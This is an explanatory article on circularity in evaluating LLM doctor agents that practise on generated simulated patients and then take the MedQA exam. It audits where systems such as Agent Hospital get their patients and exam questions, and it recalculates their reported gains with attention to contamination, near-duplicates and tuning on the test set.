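# Circularity when language models write both the simulated patients and the medical exam knowledge

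## How doctor agents practise on simulated patients and then sit a medical exam

In medical AI research, circularity means that a system's practice cases, feedback and exam share sources, so success on the exam is not independent evidence of learning. It arises with doctor agents, AI systems that treat thousands of simulated patients and then answer questions from a medical licensing exam. The patients are written by language models that learned medicine from much the same textbooks and question banks that the exam draws on. If an agent scores higher after practice, it may have learned something about medicine, or the practice may only have repeated what the language models already knew.

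### Doctor agents and simulated hospitals

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of text, which sets its parameters, the numbers it uses to make predictions. Its output also depends on the prompt, the text that a user or another program supplies when the model is used. An agent can therefore improve with practice while its parameters stay the same, because new text in the prompt is enough to change its answers.

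A doctor agent is a language model that researchers have set up to question patients, order tests, diagnose and choose treatment. The base model is the underlying language model before any practice. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, list six parts of a medical agent: perception, reasoning, planning, memory, tool use and reflection on its own actions. They also stress that such an agent never observes the illness itself, only incomplete evidence of it, and that part of its job is to gather more.

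A simulated patient is a case, written or played by a language model, with symptoms, test results and a correct diagnosis. A simulated hospital is the software environment in which doctor agents treat these patients and receive feedback. Researchers build such environments partly because real clinical data is hard to get. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), a survey, describes several of them. AI Hospital has separate roles for physician, patient, inspector and director; in MEDCO, student agents learn among simulated patients and expert physicians; MedAgentSim adds a mechanism for improving from past cases. The survey also warns that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity. A hospital would want clinical competence, which is the ability to gather information from real patients and make sound decisions about them.

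### One patient, from complaint to stored lesson

Zhang (2026) built a test environment, described in *MedEvoEval*, in which each case has three files. For an invented 24-year-old patient, Daniel, the patient file would hold what he can tell a doctor, which is that he has had four days of burning when he urinates, has no fever and had a new sexual partner last month. The examination file would hold results that stay hidden until the doctor agent requests the right test. The manager file would hold the correct diagnosis and a marking scheme.

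The doctor agent starts with only the patient's opening complaint. In each of up to ten attempts, it can ask a question, request a test, call in a consultant or finalise the case. Suppose it asks Daniel about fever, back pain and blood in the urine, and he answers no each time. It requests a urine test, which shows white blood cells, and a standard culture, which grows nothing. It then diagnoses a bladder infection and finalises the case with an antibiotic for it, without ever having asked about sexual partners.

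Another language model, the manager, marks the result. In Zhang's scheme the diagnosis carries half the outcome score, the supporting evidence 30% and the treatment plan 20%. The agent missed the diagnosis in Daniel's file, chlamydia, so the manager writes a short rule for next time: IF a young man has burning urination and white cells in the urine but the culture grows nothing, THEN ask about new partners and test for chlamydia. The rule goes into the experience memory, which holds text from earlier cases. When a later patient has similar complaints, a search program adds the three stored rules whose wording fits best to the agent's prompt. *Agent Hospital* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and other designs also store solved cases as worked examples.

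Daniel, a simulated patient, had chlamydia because his file gave that diagnosis. No laboratory confirmed it, and there was no real patient who could come back still in pain if it was wrong. If a language model wrote the file, it also wrote the symptoms, the test results and the correction. The rule drawn from this case is good medicine, but the simulation would not have exposed an error if the model had made one.

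### MedQA

The exam is usually MedQA, a public benchmark of multiple-choice medical licensing questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers that researchers use to compare systems. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020) introduced MedQA in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, with 61,097 questions from the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. The 12,723 English questions, which are the relevant ones here, were scraped from three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, so the common description of them as "the US licensing exam" is only roughly right. The collection mixes real exam questions with mock ones, and all were freely accessible online.

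The team removed duplicates, deleted one wrong option from each English question to leave four, and randomly split the pool into 10,178 questions for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the test. Because the split was random, training and test questions come from the same three websites. They may still overlap, since removing duplicates does not necessarily remove differently worded questions about the same sort of patient.

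Along with the questions, Jin and colleagues collected 18 English textbooks that medical students and exam candidates widely use, totalling about 12.7 million words and word fragments. Two medical doctors checked 100 questions sampled from the development set and found enough evidence in the books to answer 88 of them correctly. A program that writes simulated patients from standard textbooks is therefore using material that already covers most of the exam.

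One of the paper's two sample questions describes a 27-year-old man who has had pain on urination for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex once on a recent trip to Cancún. He has no fever and no sores. His urine contains white blood cells, and the culture is negative. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from chlamydia (the correct answer), lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis.

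Daniel deliberately resembles the man in this exam question, to show how much the exam leaves out. The agent went wrong with Daniel because it didn't ask about his partners, whereas the exam question gives the sexual history, the test results and four possible answers. Jin and colleagues sampled 100 of MedQA's English questions, and 98 described a patient's case in this way. MedQA therefore looks clinical, but it provides information that a doctor has to find, which is why Zhu and colleagues put it at the lowest of their three levels of clinical realism, among tests of isolated abilities.

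### The claim and three rival explanations

This section examines the claim that a doctor agent has learned medicine if practising on simulated patients raises its exam scores. Li and colleagues made a version of this claim about an agent that had treated around ten thousand simulated patients. Even if a team measures the rise in scores correctly, the inference that the agent has learned medicine may still be wrong, because at least three other things could produce the same rise.

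Recycled knowledge means medical facts that the base model already had and that the generated cases return to it. If the base model, before seeing any patients, can name chlamydia as a common cause of white cells and a sterile culture in a sexually active young man, then it learned nothing new from Daniel's case. The rule from his case may still help on the exam, because a model can have a fact and fail to use it on a given question. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use knowledge it already has, for example by putting worked examples in the prompt. If this explanation is right, a line copied from a textbook would have helped the agent as much as Daniel's whole visit.

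A near-duplicate is a practice case that has the same findings and answer as an exam question but different wording. Daniel's case matches the exam question about the man back from Cancún in complaint, white cells, empty culture and diagnosis. An agent with Daniel's rule in its prompt therefore has a strong hint about the answer before it reads the options. The benefit should be narrow. Deleting the rule might make the agent miss that one question, but would not change its answers about pneumonia or heart failure.

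Contamination is the presence of exam questions or their answers in a model's training data, memory or search results. It has little to do with Daniel. If the base model was trained on the Cancún question and its answer key, it may pick chlamydia without any practice, and may still pick it after someone edits the question so that the culture grows an ordinary bladder bacterium. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, note that a model can choose correctly by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question, and that all three earn the same mark.

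These explanations can all be true at once, and each can contribute to the others. A language model that learned MedQA questions in training may reproduce one, lightly disguised, when asked to invent a patient with a urinary complaint. The practice set then contains a near-duplicate of a MedQA question, and the rule the doctor agent draws from it restates a fact that was already in the agent's base model.

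None of this implies misconduct. The questions have been on the public web for years, models train on web text, and a team that rents a commercial model usually cannot inspect its training data. Typical cases of a disease also resemble each other, so anyone who writes a typical case of chlamydia in a young man will describe a patient much like Daniel, even if they have never seen the exam.

### A high score and a gain are different quantities

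An exam score is the share of questions that an agent answers correctly. The exam gain is a difference:

exam gain = accuracy after practice − accuracy in a stated comparison without practice

Measuring the effect of practice requires comparing the agent's score with the same base model's score without practice. If the agent scores 90% and the base model scores 86%, the gain is 4 percentage points, or about 51 of MedQA's 1,273 test questions.

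In 2020, the best system that Jin and colleagues tested answered 36.7% of the English MedQA test questions correctly, where guessing would get 25%. In 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on the same 1,273 questions, and the best reached 94.7%, against a human-expert baseline of 87% and a passing mark of 60%. Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, recorded 96.86% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. The model answered 1,233 questions correctly without having treated simulated patients and without search tools, so a practice scheme built on it could add at most 40 correct answers, or about 3 percentage points. Freyer and colleagues note that earlier exposure to MedQA could have affected their scores, and that they did not measure it.

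The rival explanations affect the exam score and the gain from practice differently. Contamination of the base model raises the score with and without practice, so much of it cancels when the comparison uses the same model. It can still increase the gain if the stored lessons prompt the model to recall a question it had partly memorised. Near-duplicates in the practice cases raise only the score after practice, so they increase the gain directly. Recycled knowledge can produce a real, reproducible gain without showing that the agent learned any medicine it did not already have.

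A gain also depends on what the practised agent is compared with. If it runs on a newer model, or gets worked examples that the comparison agent does not, the measured gain includes those advantages as well as the effect of practice. Zhang provides a fairly clean comparison, though on simulated patients and not on an exam. The same doctor model treated 200 test cases that it had not practised on, once with its memory switched off and once with a memory built up over earlier patients. With the memory, it needed 0.915 fewer turns per case, and a combined measure of quality and cost rose by 0.0483. That measure deducts 0.02 for every turn, so about 0.018 of the improvement comes directly from shorter consultations.

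The checks are ordered by how much work they take and what they depend on. Tracing where the patients, lessons and exam questions came from requires little more than the published papers, and recalculating the gain requires their tables. Once the size of the gain is clear, the next step is to ask what practice on generated patients could teach in principle. After that comes testing whether the base model had already seen the exam, and then searching the practice cases for near-copies of exam questions, which requires the cases themselves. Controlled comparisons between agents that differ only in whether they practised require new experiments. Measuring competence outside both the exam and the simulation comes last because it takes the most work and eventually requires real patients.

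## Tracing where the patients, the lessons and the exam questions come from

A source audit is a record of who supplied each text in a simulated hospital and who decided which answers were correct. It needs no experiments, since a reader can fill in most of it from a paper's methods section and appendix. Where the paper gives no answer, the auditor writes "unknown" and asks the team. Five questions cover most systems:

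1. Who wrote the patients?
2. What reference text did the writer work from?
3. Who set the correct diagnosis, and did the patient's findings already exist at that point?
4. What else did the doctor agent read, besides its patients?
5. How did the researchers choose the exam questions, and did those questions influence any earlier step?

In an ordinary hospital record, a doctor works out the diagnosis from the findings. A program that generates patients usually works in the opposite order, picking a disease and then having a language model write findings to match. A doctor agent can then score well by learning what the model tends to write for each disease. A diagnosis from a real record can contradict what the model would predict, which gives the agent a chance to learn something that is not already in the model.

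Agent Hospital is the main published case. Li and colleagues rebuilt the system between the first version of their arXiv preprint, in May 2024, and the third, in January 2025. The two versions use different patients, reference texts and exam questions, so each needs its own audit. Readers should not match a score from one version with the sources of the other.

### Version 1: eight diseases and a textbook

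In version 1, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote all the patients. Li and colleagues first compiled a short sheet of symptoms, test results and treatments for each of eight respiratory illnesses: the common cold (acute nasopharyngitis), acute rhinitis, asthma, chronic bronchitis, COVID-19, influenza A, influenza B and mycoplasma infection. The program picked a disease and a severity, put the matching sheet into GPT-3.5's prompt and had the model write a complete medical record. The team generated 10,000 records for practice and 500 for testing, spread almost evenly over the eight diseases.

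The paper names the eighth edition of *Infectious Diseases*, a Chinese medical textbook, as the main source of the sheets, and names no other. But its reference list dates that edition to 2013, and COVID-19 appeared at the end of 2019, so the COVID-19 sheet must come from somewhere else. This hardly affects the exam claim, because MedQA dates from 2020 and probably contains few questions about COVID-19, if any. But about an eighth of the practice patients had COVID-19, and the reference text for their disease is unknown.

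The sheets also contain much less information than the finished records. Li and colleagues print the COVID-19 sheet, which covers blood tests and chest X-rays in two short paragraphs. The one complete patient record they print has about fifty test results, including the level of silver in the patient's blood. GPT-3.5 presumably filled in most of these from its training, so the textbook is only one source of the patients.

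More seriously, the findings in that printed record don't match its diagnosis. The patient, Kenneth Morgan, is 42 and has a high fever and complete loss of smell and taste. A scan shows hazy patches in both lungs, and a genetic test is positive for the coronavirus that causes COVID-19, although one antigen test is negative. His file lists the correct diagnosis as a severe common cold. The program had assigned him that disease before GPT-3.5 wrote the findings. COVID-19 was one of the eight available diagnoses, and the program would have marked a doctor agent wrong for choosing it.

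Li and colleagues write that building the data included manual checks, but they do not say how many records were checked. They acknowledge that the generated records may differ from real ones. A single record cannot establish an error rate, but the team chose to print this one as its example.

### MedAgent-Zero, step by step

Agent Hospital's learning procedure, MedAgent-Zero, changes only the experience memory and leaves the base model's parameters fixed. The memory consists of a library of solved cases and a collection of rules, both of which start empty.

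The simulation has a map with 16 areas, nurses, a registration desk and a pharmacy, but what the doctor agent learns from each visit comes down to three multiple-choice tasks. It picks one of sixteen tests, one of eight diseases, and a treatment plan for mild, moderate or severe illness. For each task, the procedure in version 1 runs as follows:

1. The doctor agent gives an answer and its reasoning.
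2. The program compares the answer with the one stored in the patient's record.
3. If they match, the program saves the question, the reasoning and the answer as a solved case.
4. If they differ, the agent receives the question, its own answer and the stored answer, and writes a general rule for avoiding the mistake.
5. The agent tries the same question again with the rule in its prompt. The program keeps the rule if the new answer matches the stored one, and otherwise discards it.
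6. When the next patient arrives, a search program retrieves the three solved cases and three rules most similar to the new question. A language model judges whether the rules would help, and the useful ones go into the prompt with the cases.

The search in step 6 uses another OpenAI model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then ranks the stored texts by how closely their lists match the new question's list.

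Suppose a doctor agent sees Kenneth Morgan and diagnoses COVID-19. The stored answer is the common cold, so the agent has to explain its "mistake". It might write a rule that a sore throat and fever can indicate a common cold even when a coronavirus test is positive. With this rule in its prompt, the agent answers "common cold" and passes the retest, and the program stores the rule for future patients. The retest only checks that the rule makes the agent give the stored answer, so it cannot detect that the stored answer is wrong.

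The retest is also easy to pass because the agent writes the rule after seeing the correct answer and can include that answer in the rule. In an example from Li and colleagues, a patient has had a dry cough, a dry mouth and an uncomfortable throat for two weeks. One retrieved rule records that an earlier answer of acute nasopharyngitis was incorrect and that the findings fit chronic bronchitis better. With a rule like this, the agent would almost automatically pass a retest on the case that produced it.

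Given that rule and three similar cases, all labelled chronic bronchitis, the agent gives the stored answer, chronic bronchitis. Doctors usually reserve that diagnosis for a cough with phlegm lasting at least three months a year in two successive years. The agent seems to have learned how this simulated hospital labels a two-week dry cough, and a real clinic would probably label it differently.

In version 3, Li and colleagues describe the retest in two ways. In the main text, the agent tries the rule on the patient it came from, as before. In the appendix, the program tries rules on other questions, drawn from medical documents, and discards any that lead to a wrong answer. Testing on other questions is much better, because a rule that only names the answer to one case should not help with them. The paper does not make clear which procedure produced the reported results.

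The "Zero" refers to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Li and colleagues use it to mean that nobody labelled the practice cases by hand, which is a fair description. In version 1 they also call the method "knowledge-free", although it draws on a textbook and, as described below, a medical reference work.

The comparison with Go also fails because the rules of Go determine who won regardless of the program's predictions, while Agent Hospital checks each diagnosis against a generated record. Li and colleagues point out that simulated patients always report whether a treatment worked, whereas real doctors often never find out. This is convenient for training, but a language model also writes those reports.

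### What the agent took into the exam

The doctor agents in version 1 also learned by reading outside working hours. Li and colleagues collected about 4 million tokens (words and word fragments) from the Merck Manuals, a reference work for medical professionals, and more than 5 million from the news website News-Medical. A language model turned this text into multiple-choice questions. The agents answered them, and the program saved the correctly answered questions as a separate library of solved cases.

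For MedQA, the team took worked examples only from this library, not from the solved cases of simulated patients. Each exam question came with two solved questions based on the Merck Manuals or medical news, and up to two rules drawn from mistakes with simulated patients. Li and colleagues explain that the documents match reality well, while simulated patients provide more specific experience in unlimited amounts.

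This is a sensible way to build a system, but it changes what a higher score would mean, because about half of the material added to the prompt came from reading. If the worked examples produced the improvement, the agent could have improved just as much by reading the Merck Manuals, without treating any simulated patients.

The team ran all the simulations with GPT-3.5 but tested both GPT-3.5 and the more capable GPT-4 on the exam. GPT-4 apparently took the exam with rules that GPT-3.5 had written.

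Because the hospital treated only respiratory illness, GPT-3.5 selected the 72 related questions from MedQA's 1,273 test questions (5.7%). Matching the exam to the practice topics is reasonable in a first study. But Li and colleagues print neither the list of questions nor the instructions they gave GPT-3.5, so readers cannot repeat the selection or see which borderline questions it left out. They also settled on the rules from 8,000 patients because the agent then outscored all the rival methods, so the exam results influenced the design of the system being tested.

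### Version 3: 339 diseases and an online encyclopedia

Version 3 is much larger, covering 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments, with 20,000 practice patients per department, or 420,000 in all. The disease descriptions come from the health encyclopedia of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. Li and colleagues chose the diseases using a list of common ones from DXY, a Chinese medical website, and had GPT-4 suggest more for departments with too few. They do not name the model that wrote the patients.

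The program chooses a disease and then generates the patient's basic information, medical history, symptoms and test reports, in that order. A quality-control agent checks the result against the reference text. The diagram of this process also shows an input labelled "Public Medical Cases", which the text does not explain. If these were published teaching cases, some could resemble exam questions, so an auditor should ask what they were.

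An advantage of using a Chinese encyclopedia is that its text is unlikely to share wording with the websites behind MedQA's English questions. But the language model that turned the encyclopedia's descriptions into patients supplied much of the detail, and it may well have been trained on those websites.

One of the paper's illustrations shows circularity in a single patient. Another Kenneth Morgan, aged 55, has shingles (herpes zoster), a painful rash caused by the chickenpox virus. Li and colleagues explain that the model could set his age to 55 because the reference text links shingles with being over 50, and that it gave him a history of chickenpox because that also makes shingles more likely.

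When the doctor agent examines the patient, it retrieves three rules from its memory. The first is that the risk of shingles rises with age and about half of cases occur in people over 50. The second is that people who have had chickenpox are more likely to get shingles if their immune system is weak. The third, written after an earlier mistake, is not to confuse shingles with chickenpox. The agent cites the patient's age and medical history in its diagnosis.

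Doctors should know the rules about age and earlier chickenpox, but the record included both details because the generator had used the same facts to write it. The agent in the simulated hospital could find the link between age and shingles only because someone had already written it down, whereas in a real clinic the link would show up because older people get shingles more often.

### Which textbooks the agents read

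Li and colleagues write in version 3 of their paper that doctor agents improve both by treating patients and by reading medical textbooks. The reading could matter a great deal, because the 18 English textbooks that Jin and colleagues released with MedQA contain evidence for most of the exam questions. If the agents had studied those books, they would have prepared for the exam much as a medical student does.

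Version 3 does not name any textbooks. Its appendix mentions only "medical documents", which a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions. The team may have reused the Merck Manuals and the news articles from version 1, but they do not say so. The audit therefore has to list overlap with MedQA's textbooks as "unknown".

Li and colleagues print two exam questions with some of the solved cases that the agent retrieved for them. Those cases are four-option questions about an invented patient, in the style of MedQA. In format, they look like the rewritten documents described in the appendix and nothing like a consultation with a simulated patient. So the worked examples the agent uses on the exam seem to come at least partly from reading in version 3, as in version 1.

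The team also tested a variant called MedAgent-Zero (Hybrid), which adds MedQA's training questions and answers to the solved cases. The main system did not use these questions. They come from the same three websites as the test questions, so the hybrid's scores need a separate audit entry.

### What the list of departments gives away

Li and colleagues decided which departments the hospital needed by having GPT-4 sort all the MedQA test questions by medical department. This produced 32 departments, of which 21 treat patients and 11 do not. The test questions therefore influenced the agents' practice before the agents took the test.

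The team says that only a list of topic labels, such as cardiology, dermatology and urology, passed from the exam to the hospital. The list contains no patients, findings, answer options or correct answers, so it does not help an agent tell shingles from chickenpox.

Any large hospital would have most of the 21 clinical departments, so the team could have arrived at nearly the same list without looking at the exam. The other 11 departments are stronger evidence that the exam shaped the list. They include anatomy, biochemistry, genetics and physiology, which medical students study and the exam covers. A team that wanted to simulate a hospital would have had little reason to include biochemistry. Agents in these 11 departments see no patients and improve only by reading.

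The sorting could have revealed more if GPT-4 saw the correct answers while it sorted the questions and the program later used the same labels to decide which department's memory to search for each question. The label would then contain a hint about the answer. For example, a question about chest pain filed under gastroenterology is probably not about a heart attack. Li and colleagues do not say whether either happened, and nothing in the paper indicates that both did, but the team could settle this with a brief clarification.

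The leak was also avoidable, since sorting MedQA's training questions instead would have shown which topics the exam covers without using the test questions. The number of stored texts in the prompt has the same problem, because the main results use three solved cases and four rules, the combination that did best when the team compared several settings on MedQA itself.

### Where other simulated hospitals get their patients

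Some simulated patients are adapted from exam questions. AgentClinic, for example, has 107 patients made from MedQA questions, according to *A Preliminary Study of o1 in Medicine* (2024). An agent that practised on such patients and then answered the same exam questions would already have seen the findings and the answers.

*MedAgentSim* (Almansoori, Kumar and Cholakkal, 2025) describes a doctor agent that questions a patient agent, requests results from a separate measurement agent and refines its diagnoses over time. Its benchmarks include MedQA, cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and hospital records from the MIMIC database. In such a system, a "MedQA" score may come from conversations with patients based on MedQA questions, which is a different task from the multiple-choice exam. Almansoori and colleagues have released their benchmark datasets, so an auditor can and should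 check which questions became patients and whether any of those patients also went into the agent's memory.

*AI Hospital* (Fan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) starts from real Chinese medical records. The team collected them from a public website, had physicians review them and kept 506. As a further check, doctors from ten specialities each judged five records from their own field, and found the diagnosis, reasoning and treatment fundamentally correct in 94% of them. Real records contain errors too, but this check gives a rough estimate of how many.

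Language models still supply part of each patient in AI Hospital. GPT-4 invents a personality and writes the opening complaint, and GPT-3.5 plays the patient. If the doctor agent orders a test that is not in the record, the examiner agent reports no abnormalities, even though the real patient's result is unknown. GPT-4 grades the doctor agent's report against the original record. The diagnosis comes from outside the models, which weakens the circularity considerably. But the records were on a public website, so a model may have seen them in training.

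Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, built EvoPatient's patients from real records, which came from two hospitals and from public collections including MTSamples and MIMIC II. The dataset has more than 20,000 cases. The language model generates what the patient says about an illness taken from the record. Zhu and colleagues describe these patients as "synthetic" in their survey, which shows why an audit should go back to the original paper.

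EvoPatient also differs in its main aim, which is to produce convincing practice patients for human doctors. Du and colleagues therefore measured whether the patient agent stayed faithful to its record and avoided giving away the diagnosis. They considered MedQA but rejected it because its multiple-choice questions lack the detailed records they needed.

*OpenHospital* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) relies most heavily on language models. DeepSeek-v3.1 wrote its 12,000 patients, including their test reports and correct diagnoses, from reference material on 583 diseases and 467 pairs of diseases that occur together. The team calls this material authoritative and mentions medical encyclopedias, but does not name them. GPT-5.2 then rated the records for medical consistency, with an average score of 4.41 out of 5. A Qwen model played both the doctors and the patients.

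Using models from three developers reduces the risk that one model's peculiarities will go unnoticed. It provides less independent confirmation than it might appear to, because all three models were probably trained on much of the same public medical text. A high consistency score means that GPT-5.2 rated the records as plausible. Such a check is worth running because it might well flag Kenneth Morgan's record from version 1 of Agent Hospital, but it would miss a common misconception that GPT-5.2 shares with the model that wrote the records.

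Liu and colleagues have good reasons for generating patients. Their data contains no private medical information, so they can distribute it freely, whereas Du and colleagues needed ethical approval to use hospital records. Generated patients can also include rare diseases and unusual combinations that a small collection of real records would miss. But Liu and colleagues also borrow Kant's term "thing-in-itself" to suggest that questioning a simulated patient brings an agent closer to reality than a fixed dataset can, even though each simulated patient is based on a record that DeepSeek wrote.

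The table compares the systems by the origin of their patients. Only Agent Hospital and MedAgentSim report results on MedQA.

| System | Origin of the patients | Source of the correct diagnosis | MedQA results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Hospital, version 1 | A model's own knowledge, guided by a textbook | The program assigned it before GPT-3.5 wrote the findings | 72 test questions chosen by GPT-3.5 |
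| Agent Hospital, version 3 | A model's own knowledge, guided by Baidu's encyclopedia | The program assigned it before a model wrote the findings | The full test set, which also shaped the list of departments |
| MedAgentSim | Probably exam questions and real records; the released datasets can confirm this | To be checked in the released datasets | Yes, possibly as conversations with patients |
| AI Hospital | Real records from a public website | The original medical record | None |
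| EvoPatient | Real records from two hospitals and public collections | The original medical record | None; the team judged MedQA unsuitable |
| OpenHospital | A model's own knowledge, guided by unnamed reference works | DeepSeek-v3.1 | None |

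## Recalculating the reported exam gains

Multiplying a published exam score by the number of questions gives the number of correct answers. The exam in version 1 of Agent Hospital had 72 questions, each worth 1.39 percentage points, and the exam in version 3 had 1,273, each worth 0.08 points. Converting a gain into questions makes it easier to see how many more correct answers it represents. Readers can also spot misprints this way, because a percentage that matches no whole number of questions must be wrong.

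### Version 1: 67 questions out of 72

Li and colleagues report that GPT-4 with its full experience memory answered 93.06% of the respiratory questions correctly, or 67 of 72. GPT-4 without any memory answered 62 correctly, so the exam gain is five questions, or 6.9 percentage points. They call the result state of the art. The best competing method using GPT-4 was MedAgents, which has several copies of the model discuss a question in the roles of different specialists. It answered 66 correctly.

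A different set of 72 respiratory questions would probably have given a somewhat different score. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for an accuracy p on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 87.2% to 98.9% here. But that formula is unreliable for small exams and for scores near 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations in which they knew the true accuracy, and found that with 100 questions the textbook 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

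(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 67/72, n = 72 and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs from 84.8% to 97.0%. Li and colleagues also write that their agent outperforms human experts, who score about 87% on MedQA. But 87% lies inside the interval, and it is a score for MedQA generally, while the agent answered only these 72 questions.

The interval describes one score, but a comparison of two agents on the same questions should use only the questions that one agent got right and the other got wrong. Li and colleagues do not publish the individual answers, but in the most favourable case, practice corrected five of GPT-4's answers and introduced no new errors. If practice had no effect, each of the five changes was equally likely to go either way. The chance that all five go in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, so even this case misses the usual 5% threshold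 for statistical significance.

The result with GPT-3.5 is stronger. Its score rose from 50 to 61, and a gain of 11 questions is significant unless practice also made at least eight right answers wrong. The complete system probably helped GPT-3.5, but it is unclear which part of the system helped.

### How much the patients added to the documents

On the exam, the agent's prompt combined rules from simulated patients with solved questions from the library based on medical documents. Li and colleagues tested each separately and also tested the combination with rules from different numbers of patients. The paper reports these two comparisons in different tables, but they need to be read together, so the table below combines them and converts the percentages into correct answers out of 72.

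| What the agent had in its prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 50 | 62 |
| An instruction to reason step by step | 53 | 62 |
| Rules from patients, without the document library | 55 | 65 |
| The document library, without rules | 59 | 66 |
| The library and rules from 2,000 patients | 57 | 66 |
| The library and rules from 4,000 patients | 56 | 64 |
| The library and rules from 6,000 patients | 59 | 65 |
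| The library and rules from 8,000 patients | 61 | 67 |

The figure for GPT-3.5 with rules alone is a correction. Li and colleagues print 79.39%, which is impossible on a 72-question exam because 57 correct answers would be 79.17% and 58 would be 80.56%. Their text puts this agent 2.78 points above step-by-step reasoning, which scored 73.61%, so the right figure is almost certainly 76.39%, or 55 correct answers.

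The published curve of scores against patients starts at 0 patients with 53 correct answers for GPT-3.5 and 62 for GPT-4, the same scores as step-by-step reasoning without any memory. Yet Li and colleagues write that they kept two rules and two solved questions in the prompt throughout this comparison, and the solved questions came from documents. An agent that had read the documents but treated no patients should start at 59 with GPT-3.5 or 66 with GPT-4. The gain that the curve shows from treating patients therefore appears to include the gain from reading documents.

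With the documents-only score as the higher starting point, GPT-4 goes from 66 to 66, 64, 65 and finally 67, so 8,000 patients add one correct answer. GPT-3.5 goes from 59 to 57, 56, 59 and 61. After 4,000 patients, both models do worse than with the documents alone. Li and colleagues notice the drop between 2,000 and 4,000 patients and plausibly suggest that the agent had learned some unhelpful rules. But they compare the 4,000-patient score with the score after 2,000 patients, not with the documents-only score.

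The rules do seem to contain something useful. Without the library, they raised GPT-4's score from 62 to 65 and GPT-3.5's from 53 to 55. For GPT-4, the patients account for one to three questions of the gain and reading for two to four, depending on the order in which one adds the parts. For GPT-3.5, the patients account for two questions and reading for six in either order. None of these estimates supports the abstract, which attributes the 93.06% to an agent that has treated around ten thousand patients and does not mention the documents.

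### Choosing the best result on the exam itself

Li and colleagues saved a checkpoint, a copy of the agent's state, after every 2,000 practice patients. They tested each checkpoint on the 72 exam questions and kept the one at 8,000 patients, which beat every rival method. The next checkpoint would have been at 10,000, the end of the practice set, but they do not report an exam score for it.

Picking the best of several scores inflates the result, even when nobody intends it to. Suppose an agent always answers 62 of the 72 questions correctly, always gets three wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other seven right. Its average score is 65.5, the same as the average of GPT-4's four checkpoints. Suppose also that extra patients don't change the agent's underlying ability, so it is the same at every checkpoint.

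To score at least 67, the agent has to get five or more of the seven coin tosses right. The chance of four or fewer is 99/128, so a single checkpoint reaches 67 about 23% of the time. The chance that at least one of four does is 1 − (99/128)⁴, or 64%. The best of the four scores 66.8 on average, 1.3 questions above the agent's true level. The gap between GPT-4's best checkpoint and the document library alone is smaller, at one question.

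Real checkpoints are less random than this because they share most of their rules and a model often gives the same answer to the same question. Four checkpoints would therefore offer fewer than four independent chances. But Li and colleagues also chose how many rules and solved questions to retrieve, trying numbers between zero and ten for each. If they tried every combination, they tested 121. They don't say how many they tried or whether they tuned the rival methods in a similar way.

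GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both did best at 8,000 patients, as one would expect if more practice helped. The two results are not independent, though, since both models apparently used the same stored rules and both did worst at 4,000 patients.

Li and colleagues could have avoided the problem by choosing the settings on MedQA's 1,272 development questions. If the proportion of respiratory questions is similar there, they would have had about 72 more to work with and could have kept the test questions for a single final measurement. Their claim to use no manually labelled data also needs qualifying, because choosing settings by test score relies on the exam's answer key.

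### Version 3: a lead of nine questions on the full exam

In version 3, Li and colleagues greatly reduced the small-sample problem by testing their agent on all 1,273 questions, with four base models. MedAgent-Zero, the practised agent, scores 92.2% in the main chart when it runs on GPT-4o, and the exact figures in the appendix agree. The table converts those figures into numbers of correct answers. Medprompt, the strongest rival, is a prompting method that gives the model worked examples.

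| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 742 | 995 | 1,123 | 1,210 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 815 | 1,058 | 1,151 | not reported |
| MedAgents | 844 | 1,075 | 1,136 | not reported |
| Medprompt | 939 | 1,139 | 1,165 | 1,214 |
| MedAgent-Zero | 946 | 1,142 | 1,174 | 1,224 |
| Lead over Medprompt | 7 | 3 | 9 | 10 |

With GPT-4o, the base model answering directly got 150 questions wrong and the practised agent got 99 wrong, a gain of 51 correct answers. Chance cannot plausibly explain this gain. Even if the two had no errors in common, a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in 800 comparisons.

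The lead over Medprompt is much less secure. Medprompt got 108 questions wrong, nine more than MedAgent-Zero. That difference is significant only if both agents missed at least 95 of the same questions, leaving at most 17 that only one of them missed. Two differently prompted agents would probably differ on more questions than that, but confirming this would require their individual answers.

Li and colleagues again compared settings on the test itself. Their GPT-4o scores for seven combinations of rules and solved cases range from 1,159 to 1,174 correct answers. Three beat Medprompt's 1,165, two tie with it and two fall below it. The average is 1,167, so a setting picked at random would be expected to lead by about two questions. Four rules and three cases may be the best combination, but its advantage cannot be measured fairly on the same questions used to select it.

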